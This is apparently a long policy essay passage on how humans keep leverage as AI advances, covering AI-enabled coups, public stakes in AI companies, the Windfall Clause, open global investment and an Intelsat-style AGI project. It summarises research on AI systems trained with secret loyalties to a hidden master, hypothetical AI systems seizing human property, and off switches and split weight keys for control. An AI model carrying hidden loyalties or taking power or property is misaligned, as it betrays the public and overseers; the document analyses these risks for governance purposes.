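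Assadi thinks the crucial difference between people and animals is the ability to bargain. If ants could understand an offer, people might pay them to clean pipes. Someone selling ice cream on a beach may not understand Amazon's contracts or software, but can still own a cart under the same law. Filan was not convinced, because people do not spare pigs in the hope that future AI systems will spare people. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about such AI systems, whereas AI systems will know that better ones are coming. That may make them more cautious, but people's treatment of pigs shows how little the thought of setting a precedent has influenced them so far.

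### Who would enforce the law

A shared law protects people only if someone enforces it against AI systems more powerful than they are. Mohseni considers two possible enforcers. One is another AI system, but people would then depend on its willingness to protect them. The other is a constraint inside each powerful system, which is itself a form of alignment. Hanson would answer that robots need courts and police for their own disputes, and that people can rely on the same institutions. This is plausible if a separate legal system for people would be costly for robots to run, but it offers less protection if robot courts can easily treat human owners as a special case.

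AI systems might also police one another because they all benefit from secure property. Filan worried about what would happen if one of them broke the rules first. Suppose each of 200 independent systems has a 0.5% chance of trying to seize human property. The chance that at least one tries is about 63%. If one succeeds, the others have less reason to hold back, and Assadi acknowledged that this could start a chain reaction. The Cherokees' experience is again discouraging, since the federal government did not stop settlers from breaking its treaties even though it was much stronger than they were.

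### Losing ground without theft

People's share of wealth could also shrink even if everyone obeyed the law. Assadi expects AI systems to end up controlling most property whether or not people give them rights, because they will earn higher wages and invest the money. People could still become much richer in absolute terms.

Suppose AI systems begin with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while human wealth grows by 10%. After about 53 years, people would be about 156 times richer than at the start but would own only half of all wealth. After about 78 years, they would be nearly 1,700 times richer and own a tenth. Human wealth might grow more slowly because people spend more of their income or miss the best new investments. Europe's aristocrats, for example, were rich from land before the Industrial Revolution, but much of the new wealth went to people who built factories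 and railways.

Owning a smaller share of wealth could harm people unless everything they needed became cheap. Land and energy are limited, and AI systems could bid up their prices. If people and AI systems spent the same fraction of their wealth on these resources, each group would get them in proportion to what it owned. In Mohseni's example, people who needed a tenth of all resources to live as well as before AI would fall below that level after about 78 years, without any theft. Better technology could prevent this by reducing the share they needed. Owning a fixed share of land or energy supplies from the start would protect them more directly, as long as they did not sell it and the law still recognised their ownership.

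## Conflict inside countries and public ownership of AI gains

A president, general or company owner with obedient AI systems could come to need other people as little as an independent AI system would. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, people are bargaining with whoever controls it. Everyone else's welfare then depends on how much the controllers care about them.

### Orders that people can refuse

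Rulers have always needed people to collect taxes, run power stations and carry guns, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed in three days. Owners also depend on workers, though less strongly, because a strike costs them money.

Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, each with an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. Replacing eight of them with obedient machines raises it to 64%. Real commanders watch one another and often join whichever side they expect to win, so they tend to obey or refuse together. But each replacement leaves one fewer person who could refuse or warn somebody.

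In the bargaining model, people who can refuse to carry out repression make it harder and less likely to work, so a ruler has to offer them more. Once machines do those jobs, citizens might accept far less rather than rebel, and the country could be peaceful while most people had almost no say in how it was run. The years before that are more dangerous, because citizens who see their government automating its army know their chances in a revolt are falling. This gives them the same motive to fight now as a state that expects to be weaker later.

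### Seizing power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three main routes to such a seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the first, a leader fills an institution with AI systems that obey that leader personally rather than the law. A head of government could do this in the civil service and the armed forces, then ignore a court ruling or an election result without needing officials to cooperate.

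The second route is secret loyalty, in which people who build AI systems could train them to serve a hidden master while behaving normally for everyone else. If those systems helped build their successors, the loyalty could spread, eventually to systems that an army bought without knowing about it. A coup could succeed even if only some of the army's weapons were disloyal. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

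The third route is exclusive access. A small group controlling the most advanced AI project might have more skill at strategy, hacking and weapons design than all its opponents combined, and could use that skill before outsiders knew it existed.

The routes can be combined, as when a president offers lawful authority to a company head in exchange for access to the best AI systems. All three routes require AI that can replace experts and officials, and the more violent versions also require machines that can replace police and soldiers. The first route needs the least new technology, since elected leaders have already weakened courts and parliaments with the help of loyal human officials.

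Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to adopt rules before such systems exist. AI systems should refuse to help anyone take power unlawfully, and AI systems used in government should put the law above any one official's orders. Independent auditors should check AI systems for secret loyalties, and security should be strong enough to stop even senior staff from tampering with them. No one should be able to direct the most powerful systems alone. Davidson and his co-authors also want several institutions to share advanced capabilities, so that none gets far ahead of the others.

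These rules would restrain the same people who would have to adopt them. The paper proposes acting early, while no leader can be sure of benefiting from a coup rather than being its victim. For the same reason, states can reassure each other more easily early on. The rules would also be hardest to apply when they mattered most. In a disputed election, both sides claim to be the lawful government, and an AI system told to obey the law would have to decide which of them was right.

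### Civil and proxy wars

An attempt to seize power that neither succeeds nor collapses can become a civil war, which can draw in outsiders. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of war between great powers could contribute to catastrophe as AI advances. Its starting hypothesis is that such conflicts matter much less than great-power war, and the alternative is that they matter at least a tenth as much. The paper divides the question into three hypotheses: that smaller wars make great-power war more likely, that they increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and that they increase the expected harm from losing control of AI.

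For the first hypothesis, they estimate the rate of great-power wars by multiplying the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers back opposing sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that efforts to calm the crisis fail. If ten smaller wars start each year, great powers back opposing sides in 20% of them, a tenth of those create pressure to escalate, and efforts to calm the crisis fail in 5% of those cases, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.01 a year. If those efforts fail in 20% of cases instead, the expected number is four times as high, even though smaller wars are no more frequent and great powers are no more likely to take sides in them.

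None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues treat this as serious evidence against their hypothesis that proxy wars will increase the risk of great-power war, but think the reason was successful crisis management rather than a lack of danger. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. Leaders had hours to decide, direct lines to their opponents and some ability to restrain their proxies. Autonomous weapons and faked information could weaken all three safeguards, though AI could also improve early warning. They still think the hypothesis is somewhat likely, but accept that the increase in risk may be small. They add that smaller wars damage trust between great powers and give armies a place to test AI-enabled weapons.

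The evidence on terrorism concerns drones more than AI. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn drone warfare came later, so this training cannot explain the growth. In wars, people learn to use a weapon under fire and evade countermeasures, which is difficult to learn from a manual or a chatbot. So far, the skills that have spread this way are those of human operators.

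The third and most speculative hypothesis is that a government losing a civil war might deploy an unreliable AI system because it had no time to test it, or hand work to AI because its officials had fled. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support dismissing smaller wars in the first two cases, and that the third needs more research. They never estimate the risk of great-power war, so they have not shown that the "tenth as much" alternative is true. They also rate their confidence that a risk will rise, not how much it will rise.

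Their hypotheses cover the effects of smaller wars, but not whether AI will make civil wars more common. AI could make them less common if an automated army made rebellion hopeless. It could also make them more common, since cheap drones have already given armed groups abilities that only major powers used to have. If rebels and the government both acquired such weapons quickly, they would also find it harder to judge who would win.

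### Who keeps leverage

Some people will keep leverage over AI much longer than others. Mohseni proves that if an AI system can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group ends up no better off than if bargaining had failed. Suppose a component is worth 30% of the system's output, and three countries can each supply it at a cost of 5% of that output. They would undercut one another until the price was about 5%. A single supplier, or the three acting together, could charge almost 30%.

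The same logic explains why one soldier who refuses an order has little effect, while a mutiny has a large one. People who are easy to replace have leverage only if many of them refuse together, and an AI system that can fill any vacancy makes joint refusal harder. The result also matters for plans to control AI through chips and data centres, because such control preserves leverage only for whoever has it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group that controls an essential input stays better off than before AI until the system hardly needs anyone, even if the system does not care about people. Well before that point, everyone else needs either a well-aligned system or the small group's goodwill.

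Governments could break up such a monopoly, but competing chip owners would lose leverage over AI systems for the reason just given. A coalition that answers to the public could keep the leverage and spread its benefits. That raises the question of who should own AI companies and the machines they use.

### When capital replaces labour

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI will remove a force that has limited inequality. In economics, "capital" means everything productive other than labour, from hammers to factories. When the rich accumulate more capital, there are too few workers to use it, so each new machine adds less than the last and workers become more valuable. Interest rates then fall and wages rise, which has kept capital's share of income in rich countries between 20% and 40%.

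Robots that could do all human work would not need workers to operate them. Their owners could keep adding machines without running short of labour, and nearly all income would eventually go to capital. Ownership is already far more concentrated than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and publicly traded shares more than 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

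The gap would then grow, because some people save more or have access to better investments. If two families start with equal fortunes and one fortune grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 8%, the first will be about six times as large after a century. The best investments may not be open to everyone, since most people cannot buy shares in private firms, which rose from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19% recently. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported machines with underused workers.

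Trammell and Patel conclude that only a high, progressive, global tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. Owners can avoid a national tax by making their new investments abroad. If capital returns 5% a year, it takes about a decade of redirected investment before a low-tax country has twice as much of an owner's capital as a high-tax one, but at a return of 100% it takes a year at most. A tax haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the rest of the world and become too strong for other countries to punish, which is the kind of power shift that leads to preventive war.

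Land cannot move abroad, and taxing it does not reduce its supply. But payments for land and other natural resources are only about 5% of world income, so taxing them alone would not be enough. A capital tax also slows growth by discouraging saving, which Trammell and Patel accept in order to limit inequality.

Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, doubts that unequal ownership of AI will become a problem. He argues that if robots can provide everything, people will have everything they want whether or not they own a robot. He also finds it odd to imagine that AI this powerful would remain under human control and today's property law. He thinks loss of control is more realistic, and that people would change their ideas about property as the world moved towards abundance. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, compared with about 1% two centuries later, and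 new kinds of work replaced the old. Thompson expects people to keep paying for human art, company and performance because a human provides them, and suspects that the worry about inequality is really about envy.

His point about demand for human work is a good one, since some income will continue to go to labour if the rich want human musicians. But workers can earn wages without having leverage. A podcaster who goes on strike does not stop an army from moving, and audiences can listen to somebody else. Trammell and Patel also worry about concentrated political and military power, not just envy. That power is dangerous even when there is abundance, because robot owners who can feed everyone can also decide to stop.

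Trammell and Patel are more optimistic about democracy than their economics might suggest. Some economists think that industrial workers won the vote because factories needed them, so people would lose political power along with their jobs. Trammell and Patel reply that people can also have power because they are able to destroy, and that a society could deliberately keep enough of this power widely spread. They also think redistribution would be easier in an automated democracy, since nobody would need high pay as an incentive to work. But a widely shared ability to destroy is a dangerous basis for a constitution, because it has to be enough to worry a ruler without letting one angry person cause a disaster.

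### The American debate over public stakes

In the United States, the debate over ownership moved quickly from theory to politics in 2026. On 6 April, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Such a fund is run by the state and holds assets such as company shares for the benefit of citizens. The Decoder reports that the twelve-page paper also recommended higher capital gains taxes for top earners and taxes on corporate income from AI. OpenAI described its ideas in the paper as "intentionally early and exploratory".

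OpenAI had reportedly been discussing the fund with the White House for more than a year. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, the company proposed donating 1% to 5% of its shares, so the fund would need no taxpayer money.

On 5 June President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out of the plan. The government has already taken shares in companies in other industries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts about 30 such deals in recent years, including the purchase of 10% of the chipmaker Intel with unspent grant money. However, Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants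 50%* (2026) found no legal mechanism for giving the public a share of the AI companies. On 22 June, Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026) reported Trump's view of what a stake would do for the American people.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would require certain AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their equity, ten times the share OpenAI had offered, to a sovereign wealth fund run by a seven-member commission. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), which covered the release of the bill's text on 18 June, reports that the money would go to dividends, housing and other public needs. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* adds that the government would get votes and board seats along with the shares.

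A broader version of the smaller idea appeared in early July. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that every leading AI company contribute 5%.

None of this has yet produced a fund. The Congressional Research Service warned in late August that companies or shareholders might challenge Sanders's bill as unconstitutional. As of July, nobody had published details of Trump's talks with the industry, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expects some large public pension funds to profit from the AI boom long before any of the national proposals takes effect. Only the funds' members, as investors, would share in those profits.

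### What a 5% stake would pay

Stan reports a valuation of $850 billion for OpenAI, which makes 5% of the company worth $42.5 billion. Divided among about 340 million Americans, that is $125 each. If the fund earned 4% a year and paid all of it out, each person would receive $5 a year. A 50% stake on the same terms would pay each person $50 a year.

If every leading company gave 5% and together they were worth $5 trillion, the payment would be about $29. Delaying payments would also make them larger. If a fund earned 10% a year and paid out nothing for 20 years, the original $125 would grow to about $840, which could then pay $34 a year at 4%.

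A 5% public stake in AI companies would fall far short of providing a real income. Alaska's state fund, built from oil revenue, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill text from Senator Sanders's office. Paying every American that much at a 4% return would take a fund of $8.5 trillion. A 5% stake would be worth that only if the companies were worth $170 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. For a 50% stake, the companies would need to be worth $17 trillion, or 20 times OpenAI's valuation.

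A company that makes no profit pays no dividend, so the fund would have to sell shares to make these payments to citizens. The fund's stake would also shrink if the company issued new shares to raise money. For example, if OpenAI increased its number of shares by a quarter and the fund bought none, a 5% stake would fall to 4%.

A 5% stake would still be worth a great deal if AI companies came to own most of the economy, and the public would already own it. But until then, payments this small would give few people a reason to defend the arrangement.

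### Funds, taxes and cash

A fund, a capital tax and a cash payment might give citizens the same amount of money this year but leave them in very different positions later. A fourth option is to put shares directly into citizens' accounts.

| | What citizens own | Who votes the shares | How a later government could take the benefit back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | A legal claim on payments, while the state owns the shares | The fund's managers, if the shares carry votes | Cut the payments, sell the shares or replace the managers |
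| Shares in personal accounts | The shares | Each citizen, or a manager acting for them | Seize or specially tax the accounts |
| Capital tax | Nothing, unless the revenue buys them assets | Private owners | Lower or repeal the tax |
| Cash payments from the budget | Only money they have already received | Private owners | Stop the next payment |

A 5% stake resembles a small tax on profits, because both give the public part of what the company earns. Companies can avoid a tax more easily than a stake by investing abroad, since a share in the parent company is also a share in its foreign data centres. But a fund that owns parts of today's leading companies may not own shares in the companies that replace them, while a tax would also apply to the new companies.

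Sanders's bill would take shares without the owners' consent, which invites a constitutional challenge. It would also give owners a reason to build their next company in another country if they expected a second compulsory transfer. OpenAI's proposal would rely on donated shares, which raise fewer legal problems, but the donor chooses the amount and can attach conditions.

Alaska's experience suggests that a fund can survive while its payments remain insecure. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but the legislature decides how much to pay out. The dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 the next year, rose to $1,702 in 2024 and then fell to $1,000. A government would find it harder to quietly take money from personal accounts, because they would belong to millions of named owners. But poor owners might sell their shares to rich ones, and Trammell and Patel suggest that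 a limit on how fast people may spend could be necessary to keep some from permanently losing the assets they live on.

Trammell and Patel want to redistribute capital itself, not just the income from it, so that both power and money stay widely spread. If the state held all the capital and sent out equal payments, people could be equally rich but all depend on whoever ran the state.

### Payments without political power

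Giving people money can reduce some violence even if it gives them no power. Low economic growth makes civil war more likely. A person with a secure income has more to lose by joining a militia, and a cash payment removes the motive of someone who would fight only out of hunger.

Public ownership does less to prevent conflict that comes from a shift in power. Suppose citizens and a ruler are in the position of states A and B in the earlier two-period example, with a prize of 1 in each period and a loss of 0.1 to each side from fighting. Citizens would win a revolt now with probability 0.6, but they would have no chance once the army consists of machines. Revolting now is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to them, more than the 1 that the ruler could hand over before the machines arrive.

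A guaranteed 0.55 in each period would satisfy the citizens and leave the ruler with 0.9 in total, compared with 0.7 from a civil war. But a promise of cash is not a guarantee if the ruler can cancel it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have explained the spread of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe similarly. Elites could calm a protest by promising help for the poor, but the promise was believable only once the poor could vote out a government that broke it. A vote might also make promises of AI payments believable, as long as the army still accepted election results.

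A large fund can also be worth fighting over, because it would put much of a country's wealth in one place, as a giant oilfield does. Rules that prevent the winner of an election or a coup from redirecting the money reduce the incentive to fight for control of it. Norway has managed a state fund of more than $2 trillion peacefully, but it had strong courts and competitive elections before it found oil.

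### The state as shareholder

A government that owns shares in a company loses money when regulation reduces their value. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, lists such conflicts of interest among the questions the plan raises. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the companies may want a deal partly as insurance against regulation. The American Action Forum's *AI brought to you by the feds* argues that a government shareholder would probably protect established and well-connected firms from competition.

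The size of the financial conflict depends on the size of the public's stake. Suppose a safety rule would cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, or $85 billion. A public fund with a 5% stake would lose $4.25 billion, about $12.50 per American. With a 50% stake, the loss would be about $125 each, and people might oppose the rule if they cared more about the payment than about the danger. The government has a similar conflict even without owning shares, because it taxes company profits at 21%. Its claim on any profits OpenAI makes is therefore already about four times as large as a 5% stake. Owning shares would mainly make the conflict more visible, because shares have a daily price and might bring people an annual cheque.

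Votes and board seats matter more for the risk of a coup. If the fund held half the votes in every leading AI company, whoever controlled it could appoint managers willing to remove the safeguards that Davidson and his co-authors recommend, or to build systems loyal to one leader. A seven-member commission would offer some protection, but only if a president could not replace its members at will. A five per cent stake without votes would add almost nothing to the power a would-be autocrat already had to regulate, tax and buy from the companies.

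Public directors could also make it harder for a company's own leaders to seize power, because they could see plans and demand audits that outsiders could not. The public would lose this check if its shares carried no votes. One compromise is to put non-voting shares in a fund or in personal accounts, and give a right of inspection to bodies that answer to the legislature and the courts rather than the president. Inspectors could then check whether AI systems were secretly loyal to someone, but would have no power to order the company to build in such loyalty. Their budget would not shrink if a safety rule lowered the share price. This arrangement would fail if a ruler had already used machines to replace the people who enforce court orders, so a country would need to set it up while judges, officials and soldiers could still refuse the ruler's orders.

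## International ownership of advanced AI

A national fund shares the gains from AI among one country's citizens but does not make foreign governments any safer. In the earlier two-period example, state A would not have attacked if it could have counted on half of the later prize. Several proposals call for promising other countries a share before anyone knows who will develop the most powerful AI. Some would share only money, while others would also share votes or physical control over the machines.

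### The Windfall Clause

The simplest proposal could work without government involvement. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach roughly 1% of everything the world produces in a year. Companies could choose whether to sign, but the contract would bind those that did. The organisation that distributes the money would be the other party to the contract, so it could sue a company that didn't pay.

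O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter paper with the same title, had proposed rates that rise in steps, as income tax does:

| Profits as a share of world output | Part of those profits given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If a company made a profit of $5 trillion in a year when world output was $268 trillion, it would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.41 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total would be about $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit.

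American company directors must act in the company's interest, so such a large gift might look illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts judge a promise by its expected cost when the company makes it. For a company with a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion by 2060, they estimate the expected cost at about $650 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. This argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. If the chance were 20%, the expected cost of the same promise would be about $13 billion.

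No major AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped what investors could earn and gave any excess to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). If Anthropic earned $5 trillion and paid it all out as dividends, the fund would get $250 billion, about half of what the Windfall Clause would require. The fund would also receive some money from ordinary profits, but it is part of Anthropic, which has said little about who will benefit. The company's founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a promise that *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes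 as voluntary and revocable.

O'Keefe and colleagues hope that payments across borders under the Windfall Clause would make countries compete less fiercely for the benefits of AI. That is plausible for a government worried mainly about jobs and growth. A government that fears conquest would gain little, because the clause gives it no say over what the AI does. The clause also depends on profits, and there might be none to share if the United States took over a company that had signed it and used the company's AI to build weapons.

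### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would sell foreigners part of the company instead. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that could transform the economy, the labour market and national security. Companies would develop it under an arrangement with five elements:

- People, investment funds and governments all over the world can buy shares, and the company and its host government encourage them to.
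- Legal and practical obstacles reduce the risk of expropriation, in which a government takes property without the owner's consent.
- The company has stronger internal oversight than an ordinary corporation, such as a board that meets more often.
- The host government sets rules for responsible AI development, and may become the company's partner.
- Governments add international agreements wherever these are useful and possible.

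Bostrom thinks the present system already resembles the proposal, which is therefore partly an argument against nationalising AI. In one version, a single company leads, and its host government subsidises it, restricts competitors' access to chips and lets it buy competitors. With no close competitor, this company could pause to test its safeguards. In the other version, several companies compete, as they do now. Competition lowers prices and spreads power, but a company that pauses may lose its lead. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions. A rival state would have more to fear from the single company, since the host government would be deliberately trying to give it a big lead.

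### Protecting foreign shareholders

Bostrom acknowledges that a successful AGI company would be a tempting target for its own government, since it might earn enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame it for destroying jobs. He suggests several defences. Leaders could promise in laws and treaties not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes. The company could keep some of its intellectual property and data centres abroad. Powerful people at home and overseas who owned shares would also have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Fearon raised the problem that leaders may gain from a war while others suffer the harm. Share ownership could help with this, because a leader with a fortune invested in a rival state's AI company would share in the losses.

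Seizing a company's foreign-owned shares stops being profitable only when the assets that other countries would confiscate in retaliation are worth at least as much as those shares. Suppose foreigners own 40% of a company worth 100, and assets worth 25 are in countries that would retaliate. Owners in the home country hold shares worth 60. If their government seizes the foreign shares, the home country ends up with the remaining assets, worth 75. To remove that gain, assets worth at least 40 would have to be abroad. Even that may not be enough, because the home country would still have a copy of the AI after losing every foreign data centre, and could use it to rebuild. Growing American power could similarly make a deposit of chips abroad less of a restraint.

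Foreign governments could also control a remote off switch. In one of Bostrom's designs, several countries regularly send coded messages to the company's American data centres, which shut down if too few arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to cause a shutdown. The design depends on the United States leaving the switch in place, and the United States could still move a copy of the AI to a secret data centre without one. Six countries could also use the switch to extort concessions unrelated to their shares.

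Critics doubt that the United States could make a believable promise to foreign shareholders. In an online discussion, Bostrom replied that this problem makes the plan less likely to happen but no less desirable. He added that investors who buy American bonds still expect the country to keep its financial promises. Bonds are a weak test because a government that defaults finds it harder to borrow again, but one that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage may not need to borrow. Rival states also know that governments make exceptions to financial promises, since Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

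A host government can also pressure a company heavily without taking it over. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models without contractual limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the models. The defense secretary announced that the company would be labelled a supply chain risk, a term previously used for firms suspected of working with foreign adversaries, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). The American government would probably not treat a foreign shareholder more gently in a war scare than it treated an American company in a contract dispute.

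### Whether shares carry control

Shares can carry very different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone in the world can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares have 10 votes each and Class C shares have 1,000, and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI can own them. If 90% of the shares were Class A, 9% Class B and 1% Class C, Class C owners would have about 85% of the votes and Class A owners less than 8%. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but the proposal does not require it.

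Recent American share sales have kept voting power concentrated among a few shareholders. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in 2026, Elon Musk kept more than 80% of the votes and a claim on about 42% of the company's cash flow, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026).

Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 creates five classes of common stock and offers only one to the public (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). A holding company belonging to the seven co-founders has a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, separately chooses most of the board. The founders could give away 80% of their wealth in the company and keep their votes. They lose this control only if fewer than three of them remain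 in the holding company for 90 days. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as also allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

A foreign government that bought every share on offer would therefore still lose any general vote to the founders. It would have a claim to a large share of Anthropic's profits but almost no say in what the company's AI did. Even a majority of votes would not give a foreign state control, because the host government makes the law. The United States can order defence suppliers to put its needs first, block exports and stop foreigners from buying influential stakes. Those restrictions would most affect a rival such as China, whose trust the proposal most depends on.

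Bostrom expects shares to make some rivals less hurried, but he does not expect rivals to abandon their own AI projects. He thinks a country might rely on a foreign company only if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was dangerous for everyone. He suggests limiting any one country's holding to perhaps 20%, which is far below the half that state A needed. Such a stake could still persuade a government that was already close to accepting peace.

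### Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom compares open global investment with three historical models: the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb; CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva that several governments run together; and Intelsat, an organisation of governments that built a worldwide satellite network.

| Model | Who owns and controls it | Who pays | Main difficulty |
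|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project for AGI | One government | Its taxpayers | It excludes every other country |
| CERN for AGI | Several governments jointly | Their taxpayers | It is slow to set up and hard to protect from spies |
| Intelsat for AGI | Governments, in proportion to what they invest | Mainly governments | It needs a treaty and has little appeal to existing AI companies |
| Open global investment | Shareholders, under the host government's rules | Mainly private investors | The host could seize the shares or make them worthless |

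An AI project owned only by Americans would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. Bostrom estimates that even if all Americans owned it equally, its ownership would score about 0.96 on the Gini scale of inequality, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If founders and early investors keep a much larger part of the leading AI companies than is usual in public companies, ownership under open global investment would be more unequal than the figures for shares. The comparison also depends on a national project giving nothing to foreigners.

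The comparison with the Manhattan Project is more convincing about secrecy. Harry Truman was vice-president but did not learn about the bomb project until Franklin Roosevelt died. An AGI project run as secretly could give enormous power to a few officials. If a company and its government each had to approve a dangerous step, either could stop it.

A joint laboratory would be fairer to other countries, and great powers might find it more acceptable. But a staff drawn from many countries would make it hard to keep secrets, the laboratory might fall behind private companies, and any member could still run a separate project. Governments might find an arrangement like Intelsat more legitimate than shares in an American company, and they could negotiate to keep their profits from it free of American tax. Bostrom prefers private shares partly because they need no treaty, and partly because owners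 with their own money at stake would resist a seizure.

### How Intelsat worked

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries agreed to found Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Important decisions needed a further 12.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least some European countries had to agree. After 60 days of debate, some of these decisions needed only a further 8.5%, so the European countries couldn't block them forever. An American company, COMSAT, managed the satellite network and hired other companies to build it.

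The United States got these favourable terms by promising to renegotiate. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 limited the American vote to 40% and, over several years, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat. By then the satellites had reached every continent. The Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own network, Intersputnik, which remained small.

Intelsat is good evidence that allies can quickly agree to share a valuable technology, but weaker evidence that sharing can reassure an enemy. The Soviet Union could tolerate American communications satellites because they did not threaten its survival. In the 1960s all sides also expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States could give up later influence in exchange for moving quickly. Forethought points out that the United States may be less willing to do so if AI makes its lead grow.

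### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a tentative plan based on this history. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, so that China could more easily join later as an ordinary member. Members would stop training the most advanced AI outside the project and would hire one or more companies to do the project's work.

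The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that followed the rules, including those that had not joined, would receive 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Countries would have votes according to their ownership shares, but companies would have no votes. A country would get a seat on the board if it provided more than 1% of the investment.

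Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could run the project from day to day without anyone else's consent. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AI and when to release it, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If all shares counted, the United States and the other founders would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision without anybody else. But if the 23% were unsold or belonged to companies, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. It could then reach two-thirds alone, but would still need six of the nine founders to agree.

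The plan supplements votes with physical and technical controls. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders could use off switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt the AI's weights and give each founder a piece of the key, and six founders would have to combine their pieces to decrypt the weights. These controls would protect allies better than Class A shares in an American company, as long as nobody had made a secret copy of the weights. They would also let each founder disrupt the project, so the United States might not accept them.

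China would get much less protection. It could invest, but it would not be a founder, so it would have no off switch or piece of the key. If it stayed outside and stopped training advanced AI, it would receive some profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it refused, it would lose all trade in AI. China would therefore have to give up its best means of catching up in exchange for a promise from the countries it feared. This is close to Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, but with allies on the American side. Those allies might restrain the United States, but they would also make the project harder for China to resist.

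### Poor countries

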